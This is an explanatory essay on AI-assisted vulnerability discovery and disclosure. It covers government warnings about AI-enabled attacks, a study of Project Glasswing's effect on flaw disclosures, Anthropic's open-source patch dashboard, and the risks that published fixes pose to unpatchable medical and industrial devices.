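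None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. The NCSC said the tools worked faster and more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The FBI's warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), reported AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure operators.

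The FBI uses "critical infrastructure" broadly, to include government and law enforcement, and aims its advice mainly at organisations with online applications, customer portals and cloud systems. Its warning is evidence that attackers are attacking organisations that may own pumps or infusion devices, but not that they are using AI to find new flaws in that equipment.

The British and American reports partly support both sides. Attackers are adopting AI quickly, and the NCSC's account of cheap open models suggests that restricting closed models is unlikely to hold them back for long. But attackers still get in through familiar weaknesses, so officials have not shown that they are rediscovering the obscure flaws that researchers keep private. An attacker who can use an unprotected connection has little reason to look for flaws that are harder to find.

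### Months against decades

Restricting the best models has recently delayed comparable open ones by between four and fourteen months. An industrial controller may stay in service for thirty years, so the delay covers about 1% to 4% of its life. An immutable smart contract has no retirement date.

Developers can repeat the restriction with each new model. If open models always trail closed ones by eight months, Mozilla can use every new closed model to fix flaws in Firefox before attackers have an equally capable one. A controller that is frozen today and stays in use until 2056 can't be fixed this way. With the same eight-month delay, attackers will be able to use the equivalent of nearly every model released in those thirty years against it.

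Eight months is still long enough for an owner to isolate a pump, though too short for most plants to replace their controllers.

Keeping a single finding private might delay attackers longer than restricting a model, because an attacker who has a capable model must still choose to examine that product and obtain its software. This could take years for a rare controller, but only days for a common one or for a publicly readable smart contract that holds a lot of money. The finder usually can't tell how long it will take, and can't know whether an attacker has already found the flaw.

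## Does early access help those who cannot patch?

Companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had about four months before anyone could download a model that roughly matched it at writing browser exploits. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) measured how they used that time. The results are encouraging for people who install updates, but they do not show any benefit to people who cannot.

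### More flaws found, and fixed as fast as before

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, studied Project Glasswing's 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May 2026. For each month from October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk counted the newly disclosed flaws in each firm's products, regardless of who found them. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from using its models. Disclosures can rise everywhere for reasons unrelated to Glasswing, such as better public AI tools, so Mosk estimated how much faster they rose at the firms with access.

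Disclosures at the Glasswing firms more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. Before the launch, each Glasswing firm disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month, and access added about 36 more a month. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the extra findings were not trivial. Published finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, which is the clearest sign that the model was responsible.

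The makers did not take longer to fix flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to makers, records when it sends each report and when the fix comes out. Mosk's estimates from these records rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But even before the launch, the makers had fixed only 28% of the flaws in these reports within 90 days.

Those records cover only flaws that a maker has fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, whereas Mosk's estimate for 13 firms comes to about 470 extra disclosures a month. Many of the other flaws may still be unfixed, and nobody outside the companies can count them.

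### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic chose the members, mostly large software makers, and these might have been about to disclose more flaws anyway. Mosk therefore tried several comparisons.

| Comparison group | Period | Extra rise at Glasswing firms |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| 27 named Chinese technology firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
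| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | None |

The pretend launch showed no effect, which is reassuring because an effect would have meant that the two groups were already diverging. The 40% figure covers only the first two months of access, because some of the 26 firms may have joined Glasswing in June. That may partly explain why it looks much weaker than the others, since the rise relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in those two months, at roughly 30% and then 70%.

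Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group. Even the 27 named ones disclosed only five flaws a month on average, and Chinese law makes them report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what anyone may tell foreign organisations. Mosk compares growth rates, so constant differences like these cancel out. A change in Chinese policy in April 2026 would distort the comparison, but Mosk looked for signs of one and found none. The Chinese firms also had their own AI models, so the comparison shows what Mythos Preview added beyond weaker models, not what AI adds to human work.

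Thirteen firms is a small number, and firms choose whether to publish a flaw. Some may have started to announce flaws they found themselves and would previously have fixed quietly. The increase is probably too large to be due only to these problems, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Where the other researchers went

Glasswing also changed where people without the model looked for flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers. After the launch, those who had specialised in Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than their earlier pattern would suggest, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month. Some of the fall may continue a drift that began in 2025. Newcomers more than made up for the fall, and outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled overall.

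Mosk concludes that the displaced researchers spread part of the model's benefit to other software. That holds where the makers of that software fix the flaws the researchers find. If a researcher gives up on Windows and turns to a discontinued infusion pump, any flaw they find there becomes known but stays unfixed. Mosk's categories do not separate maintained products from unmaintained ones.

### Attackers and the falling share

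Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but because the number of exploited flaws did not change, this fall does not show that attackers lost ground.

Suppose attackers use 6 out of 400 flaws, or 1.5%. If makers then publish another 400 that nobody attacks, the share halves even though attackers are doing as much as before. Mosk calls this dilution, and describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established". The counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in attacks in either direction, but they rule out a doubling. That is somewhat reassuring for people who feared that a surge in disclosures would immediately help attackers.

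Attackers mostly did not exploit the new flaws in the first three months, but that is less reassuring for owners who cannot patch. The number of flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. That code will still be available in three years, and many of the devices will still be in use.

Three months is also too short for this kind of equipment. The exploited flaws in Chinese firms' products were mostly in routers and cameras, and the first evidence of an attack came a median of 175 days after publication, compared with zero days for Glasswing firms. Mosk thinks people notice attacks on the Chinese products later. Either way, the first evidence usually appears after the three months are over.

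### Anthropic's own record

Most of the firms in Mosk's study have paid staff to repair their products. Anthropic has also used its models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Repairs there have fallen far behind discoveries. Anthropic tracks the results on a public dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
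| Flaws that Anthropic knew had a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share with a patch doubled between May and November, while the number without one tripled.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low share. Most reports were recent, and maintainers still had much of the usual 90 days left. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the patch. And many maintainers were already overloaded before the reports arrived.

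The age of the reports no longer explains much of why so many flaws remain unpatched. By November, the reports of 1,596 flaws sent before 22 May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about 60% would still have had none. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later found many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them, so this calculation is only rough.

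Some of the reported flaws may also be false alarms. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The repair rate for real flaws is therefore somewhat higher than 12%. But outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so false alarms probably account for only a small part of the gap.

Some overloaded maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and by November about 1,450 reports had received no reply. By contrast, businesses used Anthropic's Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because these businesses were repairing their own code. An AI model that finds flaws seems to help most when the organisation using it also writes the software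 and employs people to fix it, unlike a hospital with an old scanner.

### How a fix can expose a device

On Anthropic's dashboard, "patched" means that the maintainers have corrected their own copy of the code. Anthropic warns that this does not guarantee the patch has been widely installed. Mosk's study has the same limit, since it records when makers release fixes, not when users install them. Neither source can therefore show that fixes help owners who cannot install them, and a fix may even leave those owners worse off.

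One flaw Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used in billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker pose as a bank's website. The library's maintainers fixed it, but devices whose makers have gone out of business keep the flawed copy permanently.

Attackers can then use the published fix to find the flaw in old copies, as they can with the library shared by a web server and an infusion pump. The dashboard lists about a dozen flaws in wolfSSL and one in open62541, a library that industrial equipment uses to exchange data.

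Publishing a fix can reduce total harm while raising the risk for owners who cannot install it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 devices contain a flawed library, and attackers have a 10% chance of discovering the flaw by themselves within a year. If they do, they attack every device, so on average 100 devices are attacked. If the maintainers publish a fix, 900 owners install it, but the chance that attackers learn of the flaw rises to 50%. The average falls to 50 devices, all belonging to the 100 owners who could not install the fix. Each of those owners now faces a 50% risk instead of 10%.

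Publishing the fix is still the right decision in this example, because withholding it would leave 900 people exposed to protect 100. The 100 have a fair claim to something in return, such as a warning before publication or help isolating their devices.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure attracts attacks. Mosk cites a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, which found that attacks using a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after the flaw becomes public. The study predates AI discovery by more than a decade, and the increase does not measure how many of the victims were unable to patch.

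To measure how releasing a fix affects unpatchable devices, a researcher could compare two similar groups of them, one with the flawed library and one without, and count the attacks on both before and after the release. The researcher would need to know which version of the software each device runs. If attacks rose only on the devices with the library, the release would be the likely cause. Decoy devices running the old version would help detect attacks, because owners of old equipment often don't monitor it.

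Such a study would also have to count the machines attacked, because a catalogue of exploited flaws gains one entry whether attackers hit one pump or ten thousand. It would have to run for a long time, too. Healthcare Facilities Today's *ARPA-H Announces Program to Automate Cybersecurity in Healthcare*, about a US government research programme that began in 2024, notes that slow fixes can leave hospital devices vulnerable for over a year even when their makers still support them, and unsupported devices for far longer.

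### Help from the equipment next door

Early access could still help these owners by improving the equipment around an unpatchable device. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, make the firewalls and other network equipment that owners put in front of old machines. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual. A plant that installs those patches better protects the unpatchable controller behind the equipment. Patches for Microsoft's software can also keep an intruder out of the office computers that provide a route to the controller.

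This is probably the largest benefit that unpatchable systems have had from Glasswing so far, though nobody has measured it. The benefit depends on owners updating their firewalls promptly, which many do not do.

The model can also help without finding any flaw. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped staff detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email. A water company could similarly use a model to spot commands its operators would not normally send.

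### Who got the model

None of the 13 firms in Mosk's study mainly makes industrial controllers or medical devices, and none is a hospital or a utility. Mosk places Siemens, a large maker of controllers, among the thousands of other firms. The consultancy Dialectica reported that, as of mid-April, Siemens, Schneider Electric, Rockwell Automation, ABB and Honeywell had said nothing publicly about Mythos. They may still have had access, because Anthropic had also given it to more than 40 organisations that it did not name.

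The June expansion added members in sectors such as water and healthcare. Anthropic said that many of them maintain code that many other organisations rely on, so they could well include makers of controllers or medical devices. But Anthropic did not name these members either, so a hospital has to ask the maker of its pumps whether it has used the model to search them for vulnerabilities. Anthropic could name the members that agree to it, and a maker with nothing to hide would have little reason to refuse.

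OpenAI's teams worked directly with water utilities after the attacks on US water systems, and its subsidy programme gives priority to operators of essential services. Glasswing is not known to have given small utilities this much practical help. Most of its June members were organisations where, by Anthropic's estimate, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a town's waterworks or a rural hospital was unlikely to be a member. Since October, however, either has been able to apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's verification programme.

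Anthropic excludes some makers because of their country, so Chinese and Russian companies such as Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky could never get Mythos Preview. The restriction also affects owners elsewhere, because a clinic with a Chinese-made router depends on the maker to find and fix the router's flaws. But Anthropic has a strong reason for the rule, because under China's reporting law, giving Chinese makers the model could also give the state a supply of unfixed flaws.

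### What the White House pilot offers rural hospitals

In October 2026 the White House began Project Lifeline 250, a six-month trial in which technology companies give rural hospitals free services (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). The trial deals directly with old medical devices and follows a similar one for water systems in Texas.

Under the programme, companies will help defend hospital networks and will identify and replace high-risk and outdated devices. After an attack, they will supply physical backup devices so that the hospital can still provide critical care.

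Replacement matters most for equipment that nobody can patch, and it works whether or not anyone has found a flaw. The backup devices are valuable too, since hospitals hit by WannaCry had to use pen and paper. Neither requires the hospital to have an AI model. Cisco and Microsoft are among the companies taking part. Both had early access to Mythos Preview, so some of what they learned may reach the hospitals through their products.

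Six months is short for this work because a replacement device will need updates for many years. The White House has not said what will happen after the trial ends, and so far it has announced such partnerships only with Republican-led states. Muoio (2026), in *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*, reports that the trial will also evaluate technologies for use across the country, which would make it more useful than its size suggests.

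Hospitals do not always take up free help. In June 2024 Microsoft and Google began offering free security assistance to about 1,800 small and rural hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Few rural hospitals are using free cybersecurity help, White House says* reports that only about 350 had used it by September. More than 700 hospitals had joined Microsoft's programme about 18 months after it began, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *More Than 700 Rural Hospitals Join Microsoft Cybersecurity Initiative*. A hospital with one or two IT staff may not have time even to accept an offer. Sending someone to list its old devices and arrange replacements would probably help it more than access to a model.
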